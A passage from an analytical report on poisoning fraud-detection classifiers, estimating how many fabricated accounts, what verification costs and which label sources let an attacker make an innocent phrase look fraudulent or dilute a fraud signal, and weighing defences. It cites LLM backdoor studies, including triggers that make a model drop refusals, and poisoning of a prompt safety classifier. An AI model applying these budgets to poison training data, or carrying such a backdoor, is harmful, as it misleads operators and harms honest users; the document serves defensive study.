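Operators would usually notice a general drop in a classifier's performance, so the lack of such reports is reasonable evidence that it rarely happens. A narrow attack could pass for ordinary error. A few extra missed frauds would look like any others, and customers blocked for using a particular phrase couldn't inspect the training data. The lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that narrow attacks are rare, though it is no evidence that they are happening. Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly cautious about their broader claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, and end their conference slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

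### The view that design decides

A third view is that feasibility depends on the particular pipeline, meaning everything from account registration to the release of a new model. Grosse and colleagues support this view, concluding that not every kind of attack applies to every AI system, because access varies so much. About a third of their respondents let outsiders submit inputs and see the results but not touch the training data, while a quarter allowed no outside access. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should analyse the whole system around a model. Their example is Facebook's spam detection, where several layers combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks at scale, few events reach the last one, and users don't see an immediate verdict.

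Suppose a social platform and a bank use identical boosted trees. The platform lets anyone register, treats an account as legitimate after a week without complaints, and releases a new model every night without testing it. The bank checks each customer's identity, waits months before settling a label, and compares each new model with the old one before using it. The same batch of fabricated accounts might change the platform's model but barely reach the bank's training data. The difference in vulnerability would come mostly from how each company admits accounts, labels them, and releases models.

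On this view, both sides could be right about the systems they studied, and some of the disagreement comes from generalising too far. Lunghi and colleagues wrote about card payments, where every transaction needs a card and volumes are huge. Much of the evidence that poisoning works comes from email filters, which learn from messages that anyone can send.

Lunghi and colleagues warn that operators who underestimate the threat leave themselves open to the first fraudster with an effective attack. Operators who overestimate it may accept a less accurate classifier for the sake of robustness, and so miss more ordinary fraud or block more honest customers.

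The weakness of the third view is that "it depends" can fit almost any result. To be useful, it has to identify which design choices matter and predict what happens when an operator changes one of them. It also can't say how many working systems are vulnerable, since outsiders rarely see inside them. The three views disagree on four questions that evidence could help to settle:

1. How many fabricated accounts does an attack need? Sceptics compare the number with all the accounts in the training data. Those who think poisoning is practical compare it with the few that share the target feature. On the third view, the answer also depends on how the operator samples and weights accounts.
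2. Who decides the label? Sceptics say the institution does, while their opponents say that an attacker can steer the verdict through behaviour. The third view looks at what evidence the operator requires and how long it waits.
3. What does the model give credit to? An attack on a phrase works only if the model blames the phrase itself, and not some other trait that the fabricated accounts share.
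4. Do the defences hold? Sceptics expect ordinary fraud controls to stop most fabricated accounts, and their opponents expect attackers to adapt. Supporters of the third view expect the result to depend on which controls an operator combines and whether they still work against an attacker who knows about them.

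## How many accounts it takes and what they cost

An attacker who targets only accounts with a particular feature has to outweigh just the accounts that share it, so the size of the whole training set is a poor guide to how many fabricated accounts the attack needs. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate, and published experiments show how much results from real models differ from it.

### Making an innocent phrase look fraudulent

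Suppose that $n$ accounts in the training data use a phrase, and that a share $r$ of them carry the label "fraud". The attacker adds $m$ fabricated accounts that also use the phrase, and the operator labels them all as fraud. The observed fraud rate among accounts with the phrase becomes

$$t = \frac{nr + m}{n + m}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the number of accounts it takes to reach a chosen rate $t$:

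$$m = \frac{n(t - r)}{1 - t}$$

This formula does not include the total size of the training data. In the worked example, 200 accounts use the rare phrase and 1 per cent of them are fraudulent. Raising that rate to 50 per cent takes 200 × 0.49 ÷ 0.5 = 196 fabricated accounts, or 0.02 per cent of the resulting training data. The common phrase starts from the same fraud rate, but 50,000 accounts use it, so the same change takes 49,000 fabricated accounts, or 4.7 per cent of the resulting data.

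| Target fraud rate | Accounts for the rare phrase | Share of the data | Accounts for the common phrase | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.002% | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 196 | 0.02% | 49,000 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 1,780 | 0.18% | 445,000 | 31% |

The number of fraudulent accounts needed rises steeply when the target share is high, because the legitimate accounts stay in the data. To reach a 90 per cent share, fraudulent accounts have to outnumber legitimate ones by nine to one.

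The fraud rate a phrase must reach depends on the operator's threshold, which may be much lower than 50 per cent. A bank that refuses 5 per cent of honest applicants refuses nearly five of them for each fraudster even if it catches every fraud, so at most 17 per cent of the applications it refuses are fraudulent. If the model's scores match real fraud rates, the threshold can be no higher than 17 per cent. A phrase with that observed fraud rate would then be enough to get an otherwise unremarkable account refused, and the rare phrase would reach it with 39 fabricated accounts. An operator that blocks people only when the model puts the probability of fraud at 90 per cent or more would be much harder to manipulate this way.

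The formula fails for phrases that hardly anyone uses. If a phrase has no genuine users, a single fabricated account gives it a fraud rate of 100 per cent, which is too little evidence for a sensible model to rely on. Many models give less weight to small samples, as SpamBayes did when it moved the scores of rare words towards a default value. Suppose a model treats every phrase as if another 100 accounts used it, one of them fraudulent. The attacker then needs 98 fabricated accounts for a phrase with no genuine users, 294 instead of 196 for the rare phrase, and 49,098 instead of 49,000 for the common phrase.

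### Making a fraud signal look harmless

False-negative poisoning works by dilution. If $n$ accounts share a signal and a share $r$ of them are fraudulent, the attacker adds $m$ accounts that have the signal and hopes that the operator will label them legitimate. Lowering the observed fraud rate to $t$ takes

$$m = n\left(\frac{r}{t} - 1\right)$$

If a signal appears in 1,000 accounts, 90 per cent of them fraudulent, lowering that share to 5 per cent would take 17,000 fabricated accounts. The training data would then contain 900 frauds among 18,000 accounts with the signal. Lowering the share to 1 per cent, the platform-wide average in the worked example, would take 89,000 fabricated accounts.

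These numbers are large because the old frauds stay in the data. Each time the operator catches a new fraud that uses the signal, the attacker also needs another 19 legitimate-looking accounts to keep the rate at 5 per cent. Diluting a signal with a long record of fraud is therefore expensive. A backdoor built on a phrase with no history avoids most of this cost, but the model still has to give the phrase enough weight to cancel the other signs of fraud.

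Both formulas consider one feature in isolation. They assume that every fabricated account gets the label the attacker wants, that the classifier attributes that label to this feature alone, and that the operator counts each account separately even if one person obviously runs them all.

### Tests on groups within a dataset

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) is the closest experimental test of this arithmetic. The researchers introduced subpopulation poisoning and tested it on several kinds of data. Their attacker could not see the model's parameters or training data, but had a separate dataset of the same kind. The attacker took records resembling the target group from that dataset, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training data. Each attack added 0.5, 1 or 2 records for each member of the target group.

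One of their datasets is tabular, like a bank's, with 48,843 rows of demographic information. The model, a small neural network, predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. With one added record per member, at least half of a group's training labels support the wrong prediction, so a model that judged each group only by its own labels would misclassify most of its members. The real model was more resistant. Among groups defined by education level, race and gender, the error rate of the ten worst affected rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points with one added record per member and 16 points with two. For Black women who had finished high school, accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent with two added records per member.

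The attack did more damage when Jagielski and colleagues used an algorithm to find clusters of similar people. Adding two records per member raised error in the worst-affected cluster by 66.7 points. The paper's text gives the number of added records as 48, but its table lists 48 as the size of the cluster, which would imply about 96 added records. In an image dataset, 126 added pictures produced an error rate of 74 per cent in one group. Large image models were easier to poison than small ones, possibly because they learn finer distinctions between groups.

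These results suggest that the number of accounts an attacker needs depends on the size of the group, but that the formula for an isolated feature often underestimates it. People in the target group have other characteristics that the model can still use to judge them correctly. Adding more records did not always help the attacker, and no group's accuracy fell to zero. Factors other than size also matter. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks on many groups in the same income dataset and still found wide differences in how vulnerable they were. The number of accounts that works for one phrase could therefore be too few for another with the same number of users.

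Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on purely automatic defences. If a model judges each group separately, and the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of $N$ training examples, then fewer than $2\alpha N$ poisoned examples will very probably be enough to corrupt its decisions about that group. In the worked example, if users of the rare phrase were the smallest group, fewer than 400 accounts would very probably be enough. But the proof assumes that the groups do not overlap and that the attacker chooses the labels, whereas real accounts belong to many groups at once and the operator chooses the labels.

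### The theory of targeted poisoning

More recent theory explains how a tiny share of the training data can be a large share of the examples that affect a particular prediction. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can alter a share $\eta$ of the training examples and wants the model to get one particular case wrong. They picture the training data as tosses of $d$ coins, each with its own unknown bias, and the model has to predict a further toss of one of them. In general, $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many cases a type of model can label independently.

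Each coin accounts for about one in $d$ of the tosses, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on one coin can corrupt a share $d\eta$ of its tosses. The rare phrase is like one coin among 5,000, because one account in 5,000 uses it. With a budget of 0.02 per cent, that share is 5,000 times 0.02 per cent, or 100 per cent, so the attacker can alter as many examples as the group has members. This agrees with the count of 196 accounts for a group of 200.

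The damage also depends on how noisy the data is. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if some rule available to the model fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error the model can guarantee is proportional to $d\eta$. Fraud data rarely meets this condition, because two accounts with identical features can turn out differently. For noisy data, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the attacker can force extra error of about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If $d\eta$ is 1 per cent, the extra error could be around 10 per cent.

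Even that guarantee requires some randomness in how the model learns. Hanneke and colleagues showed that if a learning method always produces the same model from the same noisy data, an attacker can make the model fail on the target almost every time. This can take as little as about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the data, or roughly 1,000 examples in a million, again ignoring constants.

These are worst cases, and they assume an attacker much stronger than someone opening accounts, one who sees all the training data and can alter existing examples. The square root comes from coins that are close to fair, where a slight change in the evidence reverses the prediction. Users of an innocent phrase with a 1 per cent fraud rate are far from an even split. The proof also requires that the model cannot infer one coin's bias from the others, so its attacker picks the biases at random. Account features are usually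 related, which gives a real classifier some protection that the theory rules out.

### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from a study of language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

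Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that shapes how a model behaves. They taught a model not to refuse requests it normally would when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

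The arithmetic for accounts may also explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. The trigger presumably almost never appears in ordinary text, so $n$ is close to zero however much text there is, and the attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. The closest equivalent for an account classifier would be false-negative poisoning with an invented phrase, which would not become much harder even if the platform grew tenfold.

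False-positive poisoning is different because it targets real users, whose legitimate accounts weaken the false link between the phrase and fraud. If the platform in the worked example grew to ten million accounts and the same share of them used the rare phrase, the phrase would have 2,000 users, and the attacker would need 1,960 fabricated accounts to reach a 50 per cent fraud rate. That is ten times as many as before, at the same poisoning rate. The number of fabricated accounts needed is therefore not near-constant if the phrase gains users as the platform grows.

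The number 250 does not carry over to accounts either. Each poisoned document gave the model hundreds of words of gibberish to learn from, whereas an account normally provides one row of features and one label. The researchers also wrote both the trigger and the response to it, which is like an attacker choosing the label. The effect may not have lasted, since in a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the association. An operator who retrains only on recent accounts would eventually drop the fabricated ones, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

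In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1 per cent of the training data for a safety classifier, which screens the prompts people send to an AI system. The classifier then flagged most harmless prompts that had a chosen feature.

### What a fabricated account costs

Many platforms text new users a code before they can open an account, and there is a market in getting past this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of doing so for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices vary by platform, from a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta to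 $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

At the US price, verifications for 196 accounts would cost about $51, for 17,000 about $4,400 and for 49,000 about $12,700. These figures are too low for a complete attack, because some verifications fail and some accounts do not last. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. After that, an account still has to reach the training data with the label the attacker wants. If $v$ is the share of verifications that work and $s$ is the share of opened accounts that survive in this sense, a batch of $B$ verifications yields $B \times v \times s$ useful accounts. At a price of $p$ each,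 the cost of $m$ useful accounts is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{m\,p}{v\,s}$$

The table uses a price of $0.26 and a success rate of 90 per cent. The survival rates are invented because the index covers only the phone check, not what happens to an account afterwards.

| Attack in the worked examples | Useful accounts | Cost at 50% survival | Cost at 10% survival | Cost at 1% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
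| Rare phrase, raised to 50% fraud | 196 | $110 | $570 | $5,700 |
| Fraud signal, lowered to 5% fraud | 17,000 | $9,800 | $49,000 | $490,000 |
| Common phrase, raised to 50% fraud | 49,000 | $28,000 | $140,000 | $1.4 million |

With the less reliable provider, every figure would be about four times higher. What counts as survival also depends on the attacker's aim. In false-positive poisoning, the platform may ban an account and still keep it as an example of fraud, so only accounts rejected before they enter the data are wasted. In false-negative poisoning, every account has to go undetected until the label window closes. An attacker who wants to dilute a fraud signal is therefore likely to lose a larger share of accounts than one who wants to make a phrase look fraudulent.

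Verification may also be the cheapest part of the attack, because someone has to operate the accounts and some labels cost money to earn. If a shop counted customers as legitimate only after they had paid for a $20 order, 17,000 accounts would require $340,000 in orders, though the attacker could resell some of the goods. But an attacker who already runs fake accounts may need few new ones. Help Net Security's *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* describes criminals who use fake accounts to collect welcome bonuses, test stolen cards and buy up limited stock. Accounts that already cover their costs could also be used for poisoning at little extra expense.

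### Whether the supply exists

Sellers could probably fill even the largest order in the table. The Cambridge researchers found that sellers keep millions of verifications available for the United Kingdom and the United States. AI companies have reported account creation on a similar scale for other purposes. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

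A network of that size could supply the 17,000 accounts in the dilution example only if at least 85 per cent of them survived. A survival rate of 1 per cent would be enough for the rare phrase. Anthropic found the accounts, partly because some shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Its report therefore shows that mass creation is possible but leaves traces.

Bans do not appear to have ended the supply of fraudulent accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) covers another allegation, made in September 2026, that again involves thousands of them. Labour may also be getting cheaper, since Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes one criminal who had automated the whole process of creating accounts.

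TransUnion, a credit-reference company that sells fraud-prevention services, reports that 8.3 per cent of account-creation attempts in 2025 were suspected of fraud (*H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report*, 2026), compared with 6.6 per cent in the first half of 2024 (TransUnion, 2025). Its business customers judged which attempts were suspicious (*H1 2026 Update to the Top Fraud Trends Report*, 2026). The figure therefore includes some honest people and leaves out any fake account that nobody suspected, so it cannot be used as a survival rate for fake accounts.

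The average rate of suspected sign-ups gives a sense of what an operator might notice. At that rate, a platform with a million sign-up attempts would suspect 83,000 of them. Another 196 would make no visible difference, but if the platform suspected all 49,000 accounts aimed at the common phrase, its total would rise by more than half. Large attacks are even more conspicuous when few accounts survive. If only 10 per cent did, an attacker would have to open 490,000 accounts to get 49,000 useful ones, on a platform with only a million in its training data. For an attack on a common feature, going unnoticed is probably harder than paying for the accounts.

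Phone verification prices are a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a bank's classifier, because a bank also checks its customers' identities. Differences between countries suggest that identity checks raise the price. A verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, 19 times the US price, a difference the Cambridge researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. At the Japanese price, verifications for the rare phrase would still cost less than $1,000, but those for the common phrase would cost about $240,000.

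## Who decides the label

The estimates so far assume that every useful fabricated account gets the label the attacker wants. How realistic that is depends on the evidence the operator uses to label accounts. The table lists the usual sources, with rough delays and costs that vary between operators.

| Label source | How an account gets "fraud" | How it gets "legitimate" | Delay | Cost to the operator |
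|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks and confirmed losses | Stolen cards or unpaid bills | Paid bills and no disputes | Weeks to months | The money lost |
| Human reviewers | Obvious abuse | A convincing history | Hours to weeks | Staff time for each account |
| User reports | Complaints, true or false | No complaints | Minutes to weeks | Little, unless staff check them |
| Fixed rules | Activity over a set limit | Activity under the limit | None | Almost nothing |
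| The classifier's past decisions | A high score | A low score | None | Nothing at first |

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for a dispute, so this evidence can arrive late, but it is strong because somebody has complained about a real payment. An attacker who wants an account labeled as fraud can pay with a stolen card. To get an account labeled as legitimate, the attacker only has to pay its bills, as in F-Secure's example of the online shop.

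Reviewers can examine an account before any money is lost, but they may spend most of their time on honest users. *An Application of Random Walk on Fake Account Detection Problem* (2019) cites an older figure of about 5 per cent for the share of manually reviewed accounts that were fake. Reviewers also differ in skill. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and paid crowd workers judged profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren. The crowd workers' accuracy varied significantly, but a consistently accurate group was easy to identify, and very few fake profiles fooled every group of testers.

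That study predates AI-generated profiles. Kohno, Redmiles and Wang (2024) asked 695 people to judge whether LinkedIn profiles were artificial. Their judgments showed biases that depended on the identity in the profile, whether the judge shared that identity, and which parts of the profile were visible. An operator therefore influences the labels by choosing which parts of a profile reviewers see.

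Fixed rules take little work to apply and produce labels immediately. For example, a platform might label an account abusive if it sends more than 100 friend requests in an hour. Because the rule works the same way every time, an attacker can find the limit with a few disposable accounts, then keep the others above or below it, depending on which label the attack needs.

### Getting caught and staying unnoticed

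False-positive poisoning works only if the operator catches the fabricated accounts, so the attacker gives them the target phrase and has them send obvious scams. The resulting fraud labels are correct, so an auditor who rechecked every account would find no errors. The model wrongly flags legitimate accounts that use the phrase because so many of the accounts that use it are now fraudulent. This attack can be quick, since a fraud label may become final on the day the operator blocks the account.

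False-negative poisoning is slower, because the accounts have to outlast the label window. If the operator has a 1 per cent chance of detecting each fabricated account each day, the share that survives a window of $W$ days is $0.99^W$, or 74 per cent after 30 days, 40 per cent after 90 and 16 per cent after 180. To end up with the 17,000 accounts in the dilution example, the attacker would have to open about 23,000 for a 30-day window, 42,000 for 90 days or 104,000 for 180. Real detection rates are unlikely to be constant, because careless accounts probably get caught early and careful ones may never be. A drawback of a longer window is that the operator's model learns about new kinds of fraud later.

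The "legitimate" labels on these accounts are wrong, so an audit could in principle find the errors. But the pipeline treats the labels as correct because it has no evidence against the accounts. Rechecking the same records would produce the same labels, so the auditor would need new evidence, such as a link to a known fraudster.

An account's age is weak evidence that it is genuine. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes they were probably "pre-aged inventory" for later use. It links them to fraud and does not mention poisoning, but accounts like these could outlast any label window that starts at registration. Starting the window at an account's first substantial activity would remove that advantage.

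### An attacker who controls the records

*Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied an attacker who controlled the source of the labels. Two Chinese websites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, let customers pay people to promote things on the microblogging network Weibo. The sites publicly listed the accounts that took on each task, and the researchers used those lists to label 28,947 Weibo accounts as paid promoters. They then trained classifiers on 35 features, such as how often other people commented on an account's posts.

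The sites' administrators could have sabotaged such a classifier by adding innocent accounts to the lists. Wang and colleagues simulated this attack, using training data with equal numbers of accounts labelled as promoters and as ordinary users. When the innocent accounts added to the lists were nearly as numerous as the real promoters, which would make them about a quarter of the training data, the false positive rate rose by more than 10 percentage points for a single decision tree and for a random forest, but by less than 5 points for one of the support vector machines.

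Those false entries were chosen at random, and choosing innocent accounts with something in common did more damage. One test used accounts whose posts often attracted comments, and another used accounts with fewer than 150 followers. Error rates rose by more than 20 points in the worst cases. These tests are the study's closest equivalent to an attack on people who share a phrase.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding promoters to the ordinary class, which made the classifiers miss more promoters. They considered this harder in practice because there are so many ordinary users, which is the same reason sceptics give.

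This attack produces false labels, unlike false-positive poisoning with fabricated accounts. The innocent accounts never did any paid promotion, and an independent check could reveal that. Wang and colleagues note that defenders could compare lists from several sites, or pose as customers and see which accounts do the promotion.

### Coordinated false reports

If an operator uses reports as labels, ordinary users can also change the labels on other people's accounts. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to fit the altered data and give a chosen wrong answer in one case. Changing two labels out of thousands was enough for a classifier to read one handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average number needed was as low as 3 per cent of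 the labels. These figures assume that the attacker can change exactly the right labels, which a group filing false reports may not manage.

Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly removed. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. The network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fabricated accounts might have missed much of it. Many of the operators also kept fake accounts that impersonated their targets, which let them report the real accounts as fake.

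BusinessWorld reports that Facebook had already removed another Vietnamese group, E47, whose members reported posts they disliked. ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook* reports that Meta later dismantled a mass-reporting network in Indonesia. These cases show that groups try mass reporting, but not how often it works. One participant in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag content, said that friends and colleagues had lost their accounts after hateful users all reported them for spam or another false reason.

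Some evidence also suggests that most reports are honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked reports and users faced no penalty for false ones. The number of reports each user made correlated closely with the number that inspectors upheld. This is reassuring about ordinary users, but false reports from a small organised group would barely affect a correlation across the whole site.

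None of these cases shows that a classifier learned from false reports. That could happen if wrongful removals entered the training data as confirmed abuse. Government critics probably share topics and phrases, and a model trained on their removals might learn to treat those as signs of abuse.

### When a model's decisions become labels

Some operators save money by training one classifier on another's verdicts. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, tested how the first classifier's mistakes could spread to the second. They altered malicious Windows programs to get past existing detectors, then added them to a new classifier's training data. To imitate labels from another classifier, they marked some of the added programs as harmless, varying the share from none to all.

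Before any poisoning, 26.1 per cent of altered programs got past the new classifier. When mislabelled programs made up 0.5 per cent of the training data, 92.8 per cent of altered programs did. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that were correct, stayed at 0.996 on the ordinary test files, so an operator watching only that score would have seen no sign of the attack.

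Adding the altered programs generally made the classifier better at catching such programs if no more than a tenth of them had the wrong label, but made it worse if a fifth or more did. The classifier could tolerate slightly more wrong labels with a second, more varied collection of malware.

The jump to 92.8 per cent may partly reflect how similar the files in the first collection were. Without poisoning, a classifier trained on that collection caught only 28 per cent of the malware in the second. The study also set the share of wrong labels by hand. A real classifier's mistakes would follow a pattern, which a new model might learn more easily.

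Operators who reuse their own classifier's decisions also can't see how blocked accounts would have turned out, just as a bank can't see how the applicants it refuses would have turned out. In the worked example, 196 fabricated accounts raised the rare phrase's fraud rate to 50 per cent. Suppose the platform then blocks every new applicant who uses the phrase, and the attacker stops. Each month, 100 more people who use the phrase try to join, and one is a fraudster. The phrase's recorded fraud rate depends on what the operator does with the blocked accounts.

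| Treatment of blocked accounts | After the attack | One month later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as fraud | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Left out of the training data | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Given their true labels | 50% | 40% | 20% |

If the operator labels blocked accounts as fraud, the attack keeps getting stronger with no further effort from the attacker. Leaving blocked accounts out of the training data stops this growth, but it also excludes the honest users whose accounts would have corrected the error. The operator would prefer the option in the third row, but it requires outcomes that can't be observed once an account is blocked.

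### Labels that are harder to steer

Operators can look for evidence that does not come from the classifier and that the attacker does not fully control. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, an algorithm that judges new accounts by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. *SybilFence* (2013) uses rejected friend requests as a warning sign. An attacker cannot control how strangers respond, but many strangers accept the requests. The 12 fake accounts in the SybilFence study had 837 friends in total, about 70 each.

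Evidence of this kind is more useful against false-negative poisoning, because an account must then pass another test before it counts as legitimate. It does little against false-positive poisoning, because an attacker who wants an account to look bad can use it to pester strangers until they reject it.

Human review adds independent evidence only if reviewers reach their verdicts before seeing the classifier's score. Otherwise they may defer to the score, and the operator will count the classifier's output twice. A similar problem can arise when users supply the labels. *Limiting behaviour of Branching Processes and Online Social Networks* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which the warning attached to a post affects whether users tag it as fake, while an attacker's accounts tag fake posts as real. Reviewers could also work without knowing who made a report, as some respondents requested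 in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024).

Operators can give more weight to reports from people who have been right before. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) describes each user's accuracy with two probabilities. Applied to accounts, $\beta$ is the chance that someone who looks at a fraudulent account reports it, and $\alpha$ is the chance that they leave a legitimate one alone. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds of fraud by

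$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of accounts are fraudulent. A report from someone with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.99$ multiplies the odds by 80, which raises the probability of fraud to 45 per cent. A report from someone who flags half of all accounts, fraudulent or not, leaves the odds unchanged. The operator has to estimate these probabilities from checked cases, and the 2017 study assumes a limited budget for checking.

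The calculation also assumes that people report independently. Five reports that each triple the odds would raise the probability from 1 to 71 per cent, even if one person had organised all five. Operators therefore need to count a set of coordinated reports as little more than one report. A patient attacker could still earn a good record by reporting real spam, then use that record to give weight to false reports about innocent people.

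An operator can recover the outcomes that blocking hides by letting a small random sample of flagged accounts through and waiting. In the earlier bank example, a model that caught all 1,000 frauds among 100,000 applications would also flag 4,950 honest applicants. Admitting 1 per cent of those flagged would let in about 50 honest people and 10 fraudsters. If each fraud cost the bank $1,000, the sample would cost $10,000. Reviewing the same 60 applications in full, at $20 each, would cost $1,200 and let nobody in, but it would produce reviewers' opinions instead of outcomes. Review may be the only acceptable choice where a single bad account could do serious harm.

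A uniform 1 per cent sample would include only one of the 100 new users of the rare phrase each month. Ten would be much more informative, because if half of the phrase's users were fraudulent, the chance of all ten turning out to be legitimate would be about one in a thousand. It therefore makes sense to sample more of the accounts blocked because of a feature that only recently began to count against people.

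Reviewing a random sample of the accounts that the classifier passed can help counter false-negative poisoning. In the dilution example, 17,000 of the 17,100 accounts that have the fraud signal and the label "legitimate" are fabricated. Almost any sample from that group would be mostly fabricated, though reviewers would still have to recognise the fabricated accounts. Using another model for this check would be cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the classifier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is.

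Even a perfectly labelled random sample includes accounts the attacker has added. If the attacker keeps adding scam accounts with the rare phrase as fast as real people who use it sign up, the sample will correctly show that half of the accounts with the phrase are fraudulent.

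## Why models learn associations and not causes

A classifier learns which features accompany fraud, not what causes it. If an attacker adds scam accounts that use a targeted phrase, the classifier can treat the phrase as a warning sign even though it has nothing to do with why those accounts commit fraud. Accurate labels do not protect other users of the phrase, because the attacker's accounts really are fraudulent.

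In a false-positive attack, the person running an account intends to commit fraud and also chooses to include the phrase. The intent is the common cause of both:

$$\text{phrase} \leftarrow \text{intent} \rightarrow \text{fraud}$$

The arrows show the causal structure, or what causes what. No arrow runs from the phrase to the fraud. The attacker's accounts would still be fraudulent without the phrase, and an honest person could start using it without becoming dishonest. Statisticians call a common cause of this kind a confounder.

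The training data contain the phrase and the label but not the intent, and the counts would look the same if the phrase really caused fraud. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that standard training rewards a model for making few errors on its examples without specifying how it should avoid them. Its running example is a model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds have water behind them, so the model can do well by recognising backgrounds, but it then fails on a landbird photographed over water. In the survey's terms, a model that relies on a feature irrelevant to its intended task is using a shortcut, and data poisoning is a deliberate way of creating one.

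A risk classifier doesn't need features that cause fraud. Most of the useful ones are effects of the intent to defraud, such as the many friend requests a scammer sends to find victims. They are worth using because a scammer can't easily do without them. The phrase is different because the attacker can drop it without losing anything, while honest people keep using it.

### Counting accounts by phrase and device

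The harm to genuine users depends on which other features the classifier uses. In the worked example, 196 fabricated accounts join the 200 genuine accounts that use the rare phrase, which raises the phrase's fraud rate to 50 per cent. Suppose the attacker runs all 196 on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and the classifier has a device flag that marks accounts run this way. No other account in the training data has the flag.

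| Phrase | Device flag | Accounts | Fraudulent | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 999,800 | 9,998 | 1% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | – |
| Yes | No | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Yes | Yes | 196 | 196 | 100% |

Among accounts without the flag, the fraud rate is 1 per cent with or without the phrase. All accounts with the flag are fraudulent. Once the flag is known, the phrase adds no information about the label, so the flag "screens off" the phrase. A decision tree that splits on the flag first estimates a 1 per cent probability of fraud for genuine users of the phrase. If the tree has no access to the flag, it can split only on the phrase, and its estimate is 50 per cent for all 396 accounts that use it.

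Every model has that problem if the attacker uses ordinary phones. The fabricated accounts then fall into the same row of the table as the genuine ones, and a model must give identical inputs the same score. Logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks will all score these accounts at about 50 per cent if they match the observed rates. An imperfect flag gives partial protection. If it missed 20 of the fabricated accounts, 220 accounts would have the phrase but not the flag, and 22 of them would be fraudulent, a rate of 10 per cent.

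To get the full effect, the attacker therefore has to remove every shared trace that the classifier measures, without knowing what it measures. The networks that Anthropic reported had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggests that this is hard at scale.

### When the label rests on evidence the model lacks

Fabricated accounts are labelled as fraud because of evidence such as a scam message a reviewer read or a payment a cardholder disputed. If the classifier has a feature for the same evidence, that feature can screen off the phrase, just as the device flag did. The poison works when the labeller has evidence that the model's features don't capture.

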